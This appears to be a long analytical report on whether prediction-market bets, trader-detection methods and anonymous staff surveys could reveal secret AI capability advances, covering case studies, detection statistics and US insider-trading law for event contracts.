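- The Manifold contract on OpenAI finding the first proof stood at 3% in April 2026, with 38 traders. An Anthropic insider could have bet on NO, but at that price would have gained only about 3% and told the public nothing new.
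- Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had 16 traders, who put the chance of no proof at 75% in February 2026. But its rules called for a refund if no proof appeared, so a bet on that answer could lose or return the stake but never win. The 75% can't be read as a probability.

Polymarket's expired 2025 contract on any Millennium problem had offered real money, and drew 228 traders and about $50,000 in volume.

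Within about a week of the announcement, the price of a Kalshi contract on P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought traders had overreacted, but that the earlier price had been too low. The jump suggests that traders either hadn't known how capable the best mathematical models were or hadn't worked out the implications of what was already public.

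Some of the surprise was therefore a failure of reasoning. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The even-rate calculation from the Metaculus median gives 0.9% for the same period. Claude later wrote that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because it had already happened. Manifold's traders had a similar clue in 2023, when a new user suddenly asked whether a statement on AI risk would appear within days.

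### Whether dates leak and capabilities don't

The table compares the seven cases for which there is information about bets or forecasts. Circle sizes are rough guesses, because none of the organisations published them. Lead times run from the first suspicious bet or known rumour to the announcement.

| Secret | Who probably knew | Bets or forecasts beforehand | Lead time | What outsiders concluded |
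|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Signatories and organisers, perhaps hundreds | Manifold price rose from 10% to 59% | 10 days | Some inferred a statement, but the date stayed uncertain |
| Altman's return, 2023 | A small group of negotiators | New wallet's owner made over $16,000 | A few days | Suspicion in a later analysis |
| ChatGPT browser, 2025 | Perhaps hundreds of staff | 13 new wallets staked $309,486 | Under 40 hours | Suspicion after the launch |
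| GPT-5.2 date, 2025 | Perhaps hundreds of staff | Four accounts made over $13,000 | Up to about a week | Suspicion after the launch |
| Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic staff with access | No contract on the model | None from a market | A leak of company material revealed it |
| Navier–Stokes, 2026 | Two mathematicians and their contacts, then an OpenAI team | No known price from August or September | 7 days from the rumour at OpenAI | Mathematicians heard an exaggerated rumour |
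| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Alpöge and probably a few colleagues | Metaculus median of 2035 | None visible | Nearly everyone was surprised |

The suspicious bets all concern dates or decisions, and the forecasts of capability show no clear leak. But the cases are not a fair sample. Unusual Whales and The Information searched for suspicious winners, so the sample omits launches that attracted no such bets and new accounts that bet confidently on the wrong date. The Riemann and Navier–Stokes cases are included because the results were famous, and a correct bet on a less famous ability might have gone unnoticed.

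Of the three capability cases, only Riemann offers even a rough test. Mythos had no contract, and the Kalshi prices for Navier–Stokes are missing for the weeks that matter. Riemann had a forecast of the right event at nearly the right time, but it paid insiders nothing. Suppose one person thinks capability secrets show up in forecasts half the time, and another thinks they show up 5% of the time. A forecast with no sign of the secret is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, times as likely if the second person is right, which is weak evidence. Five independent cases with no sign of the secret would give a ratio of about 25 to 1, but each would need a contract that rewarded insiders for betting on what they knew.

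The number of people who know a secret, or the quick payout on launch contracts, could explain the pattern as well as the kind of secret does. To separate these explanations, researchers would need unusual cases, such as a launch date that only five people know or a capability that hundreds know. Mythos comes closest to the second case because staff had used it for a month, but nobody outside the company had thought to offer a bet on it.

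News of capabilities does get out through people talking, without a market. Reuters' sources described Q* long before OpenAI released o1, and mathematicians passed on word of the Euler breakthrough within weeks. Both accounts left outsiders unsure how large the advance was. The bets on GPT-5.2 were right about the date to within two days, but they would have been the same whatever the model could do.

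## How well insiders can be spotted from their trades

Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, so outsiders can look up what each wallet bought, when, at what price, and what else it has bet on. If a contract on an AI launch rises from 5 cents to 6, these records show whether fifty fans bought it or one three-day-old wallet did, which the price chart can't show. Kalshi checks its customers' identity documents but doesn't publish which customer made which trade, so researchers trying to pick out individual insiders mostly use Polymarket.

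### Scoring each bet

The broadest search, Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, produced the $143 million estimate of suspicious profits on Polymarket. It screened more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. It scored each wallet separately in each market it traded, because someone can have inside knowledge of one event but not others. The score rises if the wallet's bets in that market are large compared with other traders' bets, large compared with its own usual bets, profitable, placed shortly before the event, and all in one direction.

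Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, which won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance. They consider their profit estimate a lower bound because they counted only purchases, left out positions under $500, and couldn't detect anyone who kept their bets small to avoid notice.

The win rate is less striking than it looks, because profit is one of the five signals and so the score favours winners. The screen also produced more than two flags per market, with an average profit of about $680 each. Most Polymarket contracts are about sports or cryptocurrency prices, where few people have inside information, so most of the flagged traders were probably not insiders. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some patterns may be unlikely coincidences, and that a winning bet may have been a hedge against a position they couldn't see.

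Even when a trader's profits are almost certainly not luck, the trader may not be an insider. One Polymarket user made about $300,000 betting on President Biden's pardons, and Mitts called the odds of doing that by chance "virtually zero". But he added that the trader could have had the information without being a White House insider, according to OPB's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026). Someone watching for a capability jump wouldn't care whether the bettor was an employee or an employee's friend, but would care if the bettor had only read the news carefully, and the score can't rule that out.

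### Skill, luck and single bets

Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School and three co-authors tried to separate skilled traders from lucky ones in a working paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026). They used Polymarket's records from 2023 to 2025, which cover 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading. For each account, they generated 10,000 random versions of its trading history, which kept the events, stakes, prices and times but reversed the direction of some bets, so that a purchase became a sale. They reversed all of an account's bets on one event together, because betting that Trump will win and that Harris will lose is effectively one bet. An account counted as skilled if fewer than 5% of its random versions earned as much as the real one.

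*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that about 3% of accounts passed a statistical test for skill. Together with market makers, these accounts took more than 30% of all gains. Nearly all the remaining gains went to accounts whose profits could have been luck. The 3% figure is weak evidence of skill by itself, since a 5% threshold would let through up to 5% of accounts even if nobody had any skill. But 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on a different set, which is stronger evidence because only about 5% would have done so by luck alone. Published studies put the comparable figure for skilled mutual-fund managers at roughly 10%.

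Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that this minority generates most of the price discovery, the process by which a price moves towards the truth. Their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes. An observer could therefore list the accounts that did well on past events and watch what they buy next, without waiting for the outcome. A list of the most profitable accounts would be much worse, because only 12% of them show real skill, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

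But traders can be skilled without knowing any secrets. Some follow basketball injuries closely or build good weather models, and the test doesn't distinguish them from someone with classified documents. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency make up about nine-tenths of Polymarket's volume, so most accounts on such a list would have qualified through trades in those markets. When the owner of one of these accounts bets on an AI launch, they may know no more about it than anyone else.

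The test also can't detect an engineer who bets once. An account that has bet on a single event has only two possible versions, the real bet and its reverse, so a random version does as well at least half the time. With five events, there are 32 possible combinations and the best comes up 3% of the time, so only a perfect record could pass. Gomez-Cram and his co-authors required at least ten events for their main analysis. They had to class three accounts that made suspicious bets on the capture of Venezuela's president as lucky.

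They added a simpler rule to catch people like this. It flags an account if its owner opened it in the seven days before an event, bet at least $1,000 on that event and nothing on any other, made at least $1,000, and then stopped trading. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758. It would probably also flag the wallet that bet on Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023.

These accounts' net buying strongly predicted how the markets turned out. That is hardly surprising, since the rule only includes accounts that made money. Nechepurenko lists several innocent groups that would also fit it:

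- newcomers drawn in by a famous event
- people who open accounts to collect sign-up bonuses
- bots built for one event
- traders who use a fresh account each time for privacy

He found no comparison of the 1,950 accounts with a list of known insiders, so the share of real ones is unknown.

### Long shots on military action

Another approach is to look at large bets on outcomes the market considers unlikely. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) defines a long-shot bet as at least $2,500 staked by one wallet within an hour at a price of 35 cents or less. The collective, a US nonprofit, found 66,425 such bets in markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Their prices implied that at most 35% would win. Only 14% won overall, but 52% won in markets on military and defence matters.

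The 52% probably overstates how much the bettors knew, because one surprise can make many bets pay at once. Before the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, eight wallets placed 19 winning long-shot bets on three contracts for different days, and a single attack settled all three. Some winning bets in the full data may also have come from people who saw news of an event and bet before Polymarket closed the contract.

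The collective also compared markets by who decides the outcome. When an institution such as an army or a central bank decides, many staff may know in advance. In those markets, 18% of wallets won at least 90% of their long-shot bets, compared with 11% in markets on elections and approval ratings, where hardly anyone can know the result beforehand. If luck and good judgement explain the 11%, they would also explain about six in ten of the wallets with that record in the institutional markets. An AI company's launch is also an institutional decision, but the comparison covered only politics.

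A second study, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026), examined 78,496 long-shot bets by 12,355 wallets. It classified 556 of the wallets as "Orcas" because they bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their long-shot bets. Of these, 152 bet on military markets and won more than $8 million there. Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while high-volume traders ("Whales") and automated accounts ("Bots") lost 1% to 2%.

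The Orcas are wallets chosen for winning, so they are bound to show good returns, and the traits they weren't selected for are more informative. More than half placed their first long-shot bet within two days of opening their account, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. They were also more likely than other long-shot bettors to bring in money from well-known exchanges and cash out into ordinary currency, as people who don't normally use crypto would. The collective couldn't identify the owners, partly because some of the money passed through wallets that pool many people's funds.

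According to the Washington Examiner's *Polymarket flags dozens of military insider trading cases to DOJ*, Polymarket had referred dozens of these accounts to the US Justice Department before the study came out. This gives the collective's list some support, but a referral isn't a conviction, and the platform may have relied on the same warning signs. The list also leaves out the soldier whom prosecutors have charged over the Venezuela bets, because he built up his position slowly. The one-event rule did flag an account whose profit matches the figure in his indictment to the dollar.

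### An hour before the strikes on Iran

US and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. For most of the previous day, Polymarket's traders put the chance of a strike between 7% and 26%, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in *Prediction Markets Face Scrutiny Over Geopolitical Forecasting* (2026). In the hours before the attack, more than 150 accounts placed bets of at least $1,000 each, totalling about $855,000.

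Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found that large sums flowed in between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, shortly before the strikes began at 06:15. Magamyman, one of the new wallets that Mitts and Ofir describe, made its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. The wallet made about $553,000.

An observer would have had a little over an hour's warning if they recognised the surge as soon as it started, and 15 minutes if they waited for the full hour of trading. In either case, they would also have had to guess how many of the 150 accounts were copying others.

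Copying seems to be common. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that before this attack and the one in June 2025, Whales and Bots piled into positions that Orcas had taken first. A small informed bet can therefore move the price much further than the insider's own money would. But imitators may also follow a confident guess that turns out to be wrong, and the average losses of Whales and Bots suggest that they can't reliably tell such guesses from informed bets.

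### How much of the move came early

Nechepurenko's Information Leakage Score leaves the wallets aside and measures what share of a contract's total price move came before the news. For a contract that has paid out, the score is

ILS = (p_news − p_open) / (p_end − p_open)

where p_open is the first price, p_news is the price just before the news, and p_end is $1 or zero, depending on the outcome. Suppose a contract opens at 20 cents, stands at 60 cents just before the announcement and pays $1. The price has moved 40 of the 80 cents it had to travel, so the score is 0.5. A score of zero means the price was back where it started when the news came, and a negative score means it had moved the wrong way.

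The score depends heavily on the starting point. Manifold's market on the extinction statement opened at 50%, fell early on to 10%, and reached 59% just before the news spread. Its score is 9/50, or 0.18, measured from the opening, and 49/90, or 0.54, measured from the low. The second figure better reflects what the insiders did, but the score is defined using the opening probability.

The score depends just as much on which moment is treated as the time of the news. For a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026, Nechepurenko got a score of +0.11, which suggests a modest leak, using the price just before the forces' entry became public. Using the price an hour before the contract was settled, he got −0.33, which suggests no leak.

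*Information Leakage at Population Scale* tried to score 12,708 Polymarket markets on military action, regulation and company news, each with at least $50,000 of trading, and succeeded with 88. More than 10,000 dropped out at the first step because their wording didn't make clear what kind of outcome would settle them. About half of the rest dropped out because the event never happened, and most of the others because they lacked a reliable date for the event or a full price history.

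Only 12 of the 88 scores were robust, meaning they didn't change sign or shift by more than 0.3 when he moved the assumed time of the news slightly. He also had 50 of the markets dated a second time, and the two dates matched exactly in only 58% of cases, below his target of at least 90%.

The method also worked poorly on the cases it was meant to explain. Nechepurenko's collection of eight suspected insider-trading episodes covers 32 markets. He couldn't classify 14 of them, because words such as "strike" and "custody" don't identify a single moment. Only one of the 32, a contract on US approval of bitcoin funds, got a score, and it was 0.012, which means almost no leak. Any insiders in that market either barely moved the price or moved it in a way the score didn't capture.

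A contract on a secret AI model would have several of these problems at once. A phrase like "a far stronger model" is at least as vague as "strike", and few AI contracts attract $50,000. The score also excludes contracts that open below 10 cents or above 90, where the formula can give misleadingly high values. That would rule out contracts on jumps that the public thinks very unlikely, which are the ones of most interest here.

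### A suspicious bettor with an ordinary history

On 6 November 2026, three days after the US midterm elections, the New York Times reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged a trader's large winning bets on the Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan. The trader had apparently bet before the release of polls that favoured the same candidates, including one by the Times and Siena. It was reasonable to suspect inside knowledge, because campaign workers had told NPR (2026) that they bet on unreleased polls, and one said it was "almost foolish" not to.

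Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, found that the linked wallets had a long history of large, risky trades and complicated crypto investments, so a big election bet was not unusual for their owner. Abrams matched deposits with trades on Kalshi and inferred that the trader may have bet $153,000 on Nebraska ten minutes after the poll was published. The trader had also bet on Michigan while the pollsters were still interviewing people. Two experts who reviewed these findings saw no strong sign of foul play.

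The trader kept the bets until election day, whereas someone trading on an advance copy of a poll would more likely have sold when the poll came out and the price rose. The case looks like a false alarm, though nobody has established what the trader knew.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective treats the same behaviour as a warning sign. In its study of the June 2025 strikes, it singled out wallets that held their winning bets to the end, because uncertain traders tend to sell once they are ahead. Both readings make sense, because a soldier who knows of an attack knows the outcome, while a pollster knows only a number that will move the price. An AI company employee who knows the launch date would hold the bet until it pays, but one who has seen only a test score might sell as soon as the score leaks.

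### How many flags would be real

Even a fairly accurate method produces mostly false alarms if insider trading is rare. Suppose insiders trade in 5 of 1,000 markets, and a method flags 70% of those five and wrongly flags 5% of the other 995. On average it flags 3.5 real cases and about 50 false ones, so about 7% of its flags are correct. The table shows how much that share depends on the false-alarm rate.

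| False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 50 | 7% |
| 1% | 3.5 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3.5 | 1 | 78% |

The 70% is an assumption that Nechepurenko uses for planning. He calculates that a researcher would need about 14 known insider cases to show that a detector this good beats guessing. None of the four research teams has measured how many insiders its method misses or how many innocent traders it flags.

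Flags are more likely to be real if an observer watches only markets where insiders are likely to trade. If insiders traded in 50 of 1,000 markets instead of 5, about 42% of the flags would be real, even with a 5% false alarm rate. Requiring two methods to agree would also help: if their errors were independent, about half of the double flags in the original example would be real. But most of the methods look for large, well-timed winning bets, often from new accounts, so a lucky newcomer could easily trigger two of them.

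### Warnings before the event

Nearly all of these methods work only once the outcome is known. Mitts and Ofir's score and the one-event rule both use profit, and a wallet qualifies as an Orca by winning. The leakage score can be calculated before a contract is settled, but only after the news is public, which is too late to give advance warning of a capability jump.

Observers can see some signals as soon as someone places a bet, including the age of the account, the size of the stake, the price paid, where the money came from and whether the bet is a long shot. About half of long-shot bets in military markets have won, so observers have good reason to take notice of them there. Across all of Polymarket, only about one in seven has won, and the collective gives no separate figure for AI contracts.

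Nechepurenko wants to build a detector that works while a market is still open. It would combine order flow with a measure of how new a wallet is, how concentrated its funding is and how late it entered. In late April 2026 he began recording every trade as it happened, but he had yet to train and test the full detector when he revised his paper in May.

A careful insider could also stay below published thresholds. A $490 stake is too small for Mitts and Ofir's screen, but at 5 cents per contract it would earn about $9,300 if the bet won and the order didn't move the price. The insider could split a larger bet among several wallets, spread it over days, or open an account months earlier and place some ordinary bets first. These precautions take time, so the easiest insiders to spot are those who rush to bet just before the news, and their bets give the least warning.

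Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a company is hiding a jump that would soon be announced, and a 26% chance that at least one of the 30 people who knew of it would bet. Suppose also that a live detector flags 70% of informed bets and has a 5% false-alarm rate, which is optimistic because the published methods rely on hindsight. If there is a jump, the chance of a flag is about 22%, including false alarms. A flag would raise the observer's estimate from 5% to about 19%, enough to justify asking the company some questions. The absence of a flag would lower it only to about 4%, because even if there were a jump, probably none of the 30 would have bet.

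## What an insider risks by betting

Whether any of those 30 people would bet depends largely on what they could lose. An AI company employee who bets on a secret model risks their job, their company shares and possibly prison. US law on such bets is unsettled, and the first criminal trial over insider trading on a prediction market began only on 7 December 2026. The defendant is a soldier, and his main defences would probably help an AI engineer less.

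### Why the law on shares doesn't settle it

US courts recognise two theories of insider trading. Under the classical theory, people who work for a company owe a duty to its shareholders, and commit fraud if they trade its shares on important facts that the shareholders don't know. Under the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), people commit fraud if they trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. They can be guilty even if they owe no duty to the person on the other side of the trade.

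Both theories require a trade in securities, such as shares or bonds. Mitts and Ofir think contracts on political or economic events are unlikely to count as securities. Contracts on an AI launch or test score probably don't count either, since they give the buyer no claim on the company.

The law is clearer for an insider who trades shares than for one who bets. A Google employee who bought Alphabet shares because of a secret model would come under the classical theory of insider trading. An OpenAI engineer who bought a chip supplier's shares for the same reason could come under the misappropriation theory.

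### The commodities rule and wire fraud

Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, bans deception in connection with futures, commodity sales and swaps. Swaps are a broad class of contracts whose payments depend on later events. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that the rule creates no general duty to reveal secrets before trading. Traders generally break it only if they deceptively obtain or use confidential information in breach of an existing duty to its source. So a grain company can trade on its own private crop forecasts, and an outsider can bet on a guess about a new AI model.

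An AI company employee who promised confidentiality and then bet on secret test scores would probably break the rule. Macey and Enriques, who oppose any wider ban, expect the rule to apply to contracts on corporate events much as insider trading law applies to shares.

In February 2026 the CFTC issued an advisory confirming that it could use the rule against prediction-market traders. According to the advisory, two traders whom an exchange had disciplined had "potentially" violated the rule. One was a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and the other was a political candidate, and both received modest fines. At that point the CFTC had never tested the rule against a prediction-market trader who contested the case in court.

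Lawyers quoted in Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* warn that federal power to police these markets depends on whether event contracts are swaps. Prosecutors use a definition of swaps that covers contracts on events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". In November 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan decided that one platform's sports contracts were not swaps, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*.

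A contract on OpenAI's next flagship model looks more like a swap than a football bet does, because a launch affects the company's sales and its rivals' plans. A contract on whether AI will prove a famous conjecture is harder to classify, because a proof may have few direct commercial effects.

Wire fraud, or fraud committed through electronic communications, doesn't require a swap. But a federal appeals court limited its use in *United States v. Chastain* (2025), a case about insider trading in NFTs, a type of digital collectible. Mitts and Ofir write that after this decision, the stolen information must have had commercial value to the party it came from. They doubt that military plans or a celebrity's engagement would always meet this requirement.

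An AI company's secret test scores should pass it more easily, because companies hold models back partly to stop competitors from learning about them. A launch date might pass too, since rivals could time their own releases around it. Information about a dangerous ability is a doubtful case if the company has no plan to sell the ability and would merely be embarrassed to admit it.

### New rules and other countries

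The CFTC finished two sets of rules in late 2026. One takes effect on 29 January 2027 and will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). The other, approved on 4 December, sets out how the agency will judge contracts linked to terrorism, war, gaming or illegal acts (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). An ordinary contract on an AI release falls into none of those categories.

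By August, members of Congress had introduced at least eight bills on insider trading in prediction markets. Two would bar federal officials and their staff from trading on secret information, but wouldn't cover an engineer at a private company. Prosecutors pursuing company staff are therefore relying on general fraud law, and no jury has yet decided how far that law applies to event contracts.

Few cases have tested the laws of other countries. Israel has indicted a civilian and an army reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information to bet on Polymarket. Mitts and Ofir think this prosecution is close to the rule they want in the United States, under which a trader is liable for breaching a duty of confidence whether or not the contract is a security. But the case concerned military secrets, so it is of little help in predicting how an Israeli court would treat an employee who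 bet on a company's product.

### The Maduro, Google and KPMG cases

Gannon Van Dyke, a US Special Forces master sergeant, helped plan the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to his indictment, he signed a confidentiality agreement about the mission on 8 December 2025 and opened a Polymarket account on 26 December. Over the next week he allegedly placed 13 bets totalling $33,934 on Maduro's removal and on US forces entering Venezuela. The bets made him about $409,000. He then asked Polymarket to delete his account, which prosecutors call an attempt to hide his identity. Polymarket says it had flagged his trades to the authorities.

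Prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke in April 2026 with five offences: stealing confidential government information, using it for personal gain, commodities fraud, wire fraud and a transaction in criminal proceeds. The most serious fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The CFTC sued him separately. He pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

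His lawyers have several arguments, and they would carry different weight for an AI engineer:

- They say the contracts were bets rather than swaps. At an October hearing one of them told Judge Margaret Garnett "This is gambling, not hedging", and the judge asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth (Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, describes the exchange). Garnett later refused to dismiss the case and left the question for trial. The answer could decide three of the five charges. An AI launch has a more obvious commercial effect than a change of president.
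- They say government secrets aren't property under the wire fraud law, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. An AI company would have less trouble showing that its unreleased technology is property.
- They say he could have relied on public information. This might work for an engineer who bet on a launch date that half the internet was already guessing. It would work badly for a capability that nobody outside had heard of, so the bets that would tell the public most are also the hardest to defend.
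- They say he never disclosed the operation and so kept his confidentiality agreements. Garnett has barred them from presenting this to the jury as a defence to insider trading. An engineer who told nobody anything and only placed a bet would face the same difficulty.

Two of the five charges concern government information and wouldn't apply to a company employee. Commodities fraud and wire fraud could.

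The closest case to one at an AI company involves Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer. In May 2026 prosecutors charged him with using Google's unpublished search data to bet on its annual "Year in Search" rankings, and the CFTC filed a parallel civil suit. He allegedly traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon" and made about $1.2 million, partly by betting that the musicians Kendrick Lamar and d4vd would appear in the rankings. He was a former Google engineer by a later hearing, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. In the latest reported step, his lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

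The search rankings were secret, but the company was going to publish them anyway, as it would a launch date. A court that accepts the charges would have little reason to reject similar ones against an engineer who bet on a forthcoming model.

The third case involves much smaller sums, about $22,000 in total. In September 2026 news outlets reported that prosecutors were preparing to charge an employee of the accounting firm KPMG over Polymarket bets on the earnings of companies that KPMG audited. Nearly all the bets were correct. Prosecutors had filed no charges by 15 September, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Roughly $22,000 of Near-Perfect Earnings Bets on KPMG's Audit Clients* (2026). If the reports are right, even bets of this size can attract prosecutors' attention.

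### What employers and platforms do

OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 for using confidential information in prediction markets. Companies have long banned staff from profiting from confidential information, and some policies now name prediction markets, so an employee can't easily claim not to have known the rule. An employer could compare the time of a suspicious trade with its records of who had opened which files, and dismiss someone on evidence too weak for a conviction. It also wouldn't have to convince a jury that a prediction-market contract is a swap.

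In early 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket changed their rules to bar people from trading contracts tied to their employers. As Levin and colleagues note, some platforms ban more than the law does. A receptionist at Anthropic who knows nothing about its models would break such rules by betting on the next one, but probably wouldn't break the law. In June Kalshi said it would ask traders in some sensitive markets about their jobs and set up a way for people to report suspected insiders, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026).

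Platforms are looking at small trades as well as large ones. In October, Kalshi examined a handful of small long-shot bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*, 2026). Kalshi also reported a government teleprompter operator who seems to have made about $90,000 from bets on President Trump's speeches (Law360, *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*).

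The authorities identified both Van Dyke and Spagnuolo, who allegedly used Polymarket, though Mitts and Ofir worry that its unclear legal status makes it the safer place for insiders to trade. Polymarket's records are also permanent, so an insider who isn't caught this year could still lose a job over the bet later.

### When a bet is worth the risk

Suppose an engineer in a subsidised market of the size described earlier could make $23,000 by pushing a contract on a secret model from 5% to 50%. If caught, the engineer would lose $3 million. That might be $2 million in shares, close to what Kokotajlo put at risk, plus $1 million for lost pay, legal costs and the chance of prison.

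If *G* is the gain, *L* the loss and *p* the chance of being caught, the bet breaks even when

(1 − p) × G = p × L, or p = G / (G + L)

Here *p* is 23,000/3,023,000, or about 0.8%, so the engineer should bet only if the chance of being caught is lower than that. Most people would want an even lower chance, because losing most of what they own hurts them more than many small losses that add up to the same sum.

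This calculation also assumes that the bet is certain to win. Suppose the company has only a 30% chance of announcing the model in time, and the engineer loses the $6,400 stake if it doesn't. If only winning bets attract attention, the bet is worth making only if the engineer's chance of being caught after a win is at most 0.27%.

Nobody knows the chance of being caught, but OpenAI's record allows a rough guess. Unusual Whales flagged 60 wallets for suspicious bets on the company, and OpenAI has publicly dismissed one person. If each wallet belonged to a different employee, the rate would be about 1.7%, twice the break-even figure. If only ten of the owners were employees, it would be 10%. The true rate could be lower than either, since careful insiders may have escaped the list, or higher if OpenAI has dismissed others quietly. Scrutiny has also increased since most of those bets.

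A sponsor could try to raise the reward. The table shows the profit an engineer with $3 million at stake would need, and what it would take to provide it under a market scoring rule if the engineer pushes the price from 5% to 50%.

| Chance of being caught | Profit needed | Engineer's stake | Sponsor's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $15,000 | $4,200 | $20,000 |
| 1% | $30,000 | $8,400 | $39,000 |
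| 10% | $333,000 | $93,000 | $430,000 |
| 25% | $1 million | $279,000 | $1.3 million |

If the chance of being caught is 10%, the sponsor must be ready to lose about $430,000 on a single question. The average cost would be far lower, at most about $29,000 if 5% was a fair starting estimate, because most such questions would resolve to NO. But the engineer would need $93,000 to bet, and a trade that large would be easier to notice.

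A large subsidy could also attract the regulator's attention. Macey and Enriques want exchanges and the CFTC to exclude contracts that give people a severe incentive to reveal confidential information. A $430,000 reward for the staff of one AI company seems like such an incentive.

People take these risks when the prize is big enough. For an employee with $3 million to lose, a bet that could gain $1.2 million, as Spagnuolo's did, would be worth making at up to a 29% chance of being caught. The four accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made only $13,000 between them. If one employee with $3 million at stake owned all four, the bet was worth making only if the chance of being caught was below 0.43%. The owners may have had much less to lose, may have thought they were safe, or may never have worked at OpenAI.

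### Who is left to bet

Contractors and outside testers have the clearest financial reason to bet. A contractor who stood to lose $100,000 could accept a 19% chance of being caught for the same $23,000. Some contractors and testers learn of a model early, as GPT-4's outside testers did. But they usually have only partial information, such as how the model answers questions in their own field, and may not know whether or when the company will release it.

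Friends and relatives of staff don't risk losing a job or company shares, but a tip can still cause legal trouble for both them and the insider. In share trading, someone who trades on a tip is liable if the insider breached a duty by sharing it for some benefit, not necessarily money, and the trader knew or should have known this. Rule 180.1 also applies to tips. A friend who has heard only that "something big" is coming knows enough to bet on a launch, but not enough to judge how far ahead the model is.

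Employees of rival companies can bet without breaking the ban on contracts tied to their own employer, though Kalshi's rules for its Mythos contract excluded anyone with important non-public information. Rival employees owe the company they are betting on no direct duty of confidence, unless they heard a rumour through someone else's breach. But they may have heard only a garbled version, like the rumour of two solved Millennium problems that reached OpenAI, and if a market were full of such traders, its price would reflect the error.

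People who have left a company can no longer be fired, but they may still hold its shares and usually still owe it confidentiality. What they know also soon goes out of date. Someone who left six months before a model finished training might know that the project existed but not how well it turned out.

All these groups know less than an engineer who has read the test scores. As the legal and financial risks rise, the best-informed people stop betting first, and the market price depends more on rumour.

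### Betting for the public good

An employee who believes a hidden model is dangerous may not care about the $3 million. They might bet to move the price and alert the public, and even give the winnings away. But neither Rule 180.1 nor the wire fraud law, as the lawyers and scholars here describe them, makes an exception for good motives. ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reports that prosecutors in the Maduro case describe the crime as taking information Van Dyke had pledged to keep confidential and using it "to make a personal profit". An employee who donated the profit would still have made it. The donation might persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges or a judge to pass a lighter sentence, but counting on either would be risky.

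Because the offence requires deception, an employee who told the company about the bet beforehand would have a stronger defence. But the company could then dismiss them, cut off their access and perhaps announce the model when and how it chose.

Whistleblower laws protect certain reports of wrongdoing, and an insider would struggle to argue that buying 1,000 contracts is a report. A bet is also a poor way to raise a concern, because people can't tell from a price why they should worry, and if reporters later identified the bettor, the company could claim the insider did it for the winnings.

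## Surveys and internal markets among AI company staff

An employee who would never risk a bet might still answer a survey if nobody could trace the answer. Some survey designs protect people with something to hide, and others give extra weight to a well-informed minority. Both work much better when hundreds of staff know the secret than when five do.

### Hiding each answer behind a coin toss

Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed using chance to obscure people's answers so that even the interviewer couldn't tell what any one answer meant. Bogomolny's *How to Ask an Embarrassing Question* describes a version with coins. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it comes up heads. If it comes up tails, they toss again and let the second toss decide between yes and no, so anyone who says yes can attribute the answer to the coin.

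The organiser can still estimate how many people have the secret. If nobody did, about a quarter of the answers would be yes because of the second toss. If *M* people answer and *N* of them say yes, the estimated share who know is

2 × (N/M − 1/4)

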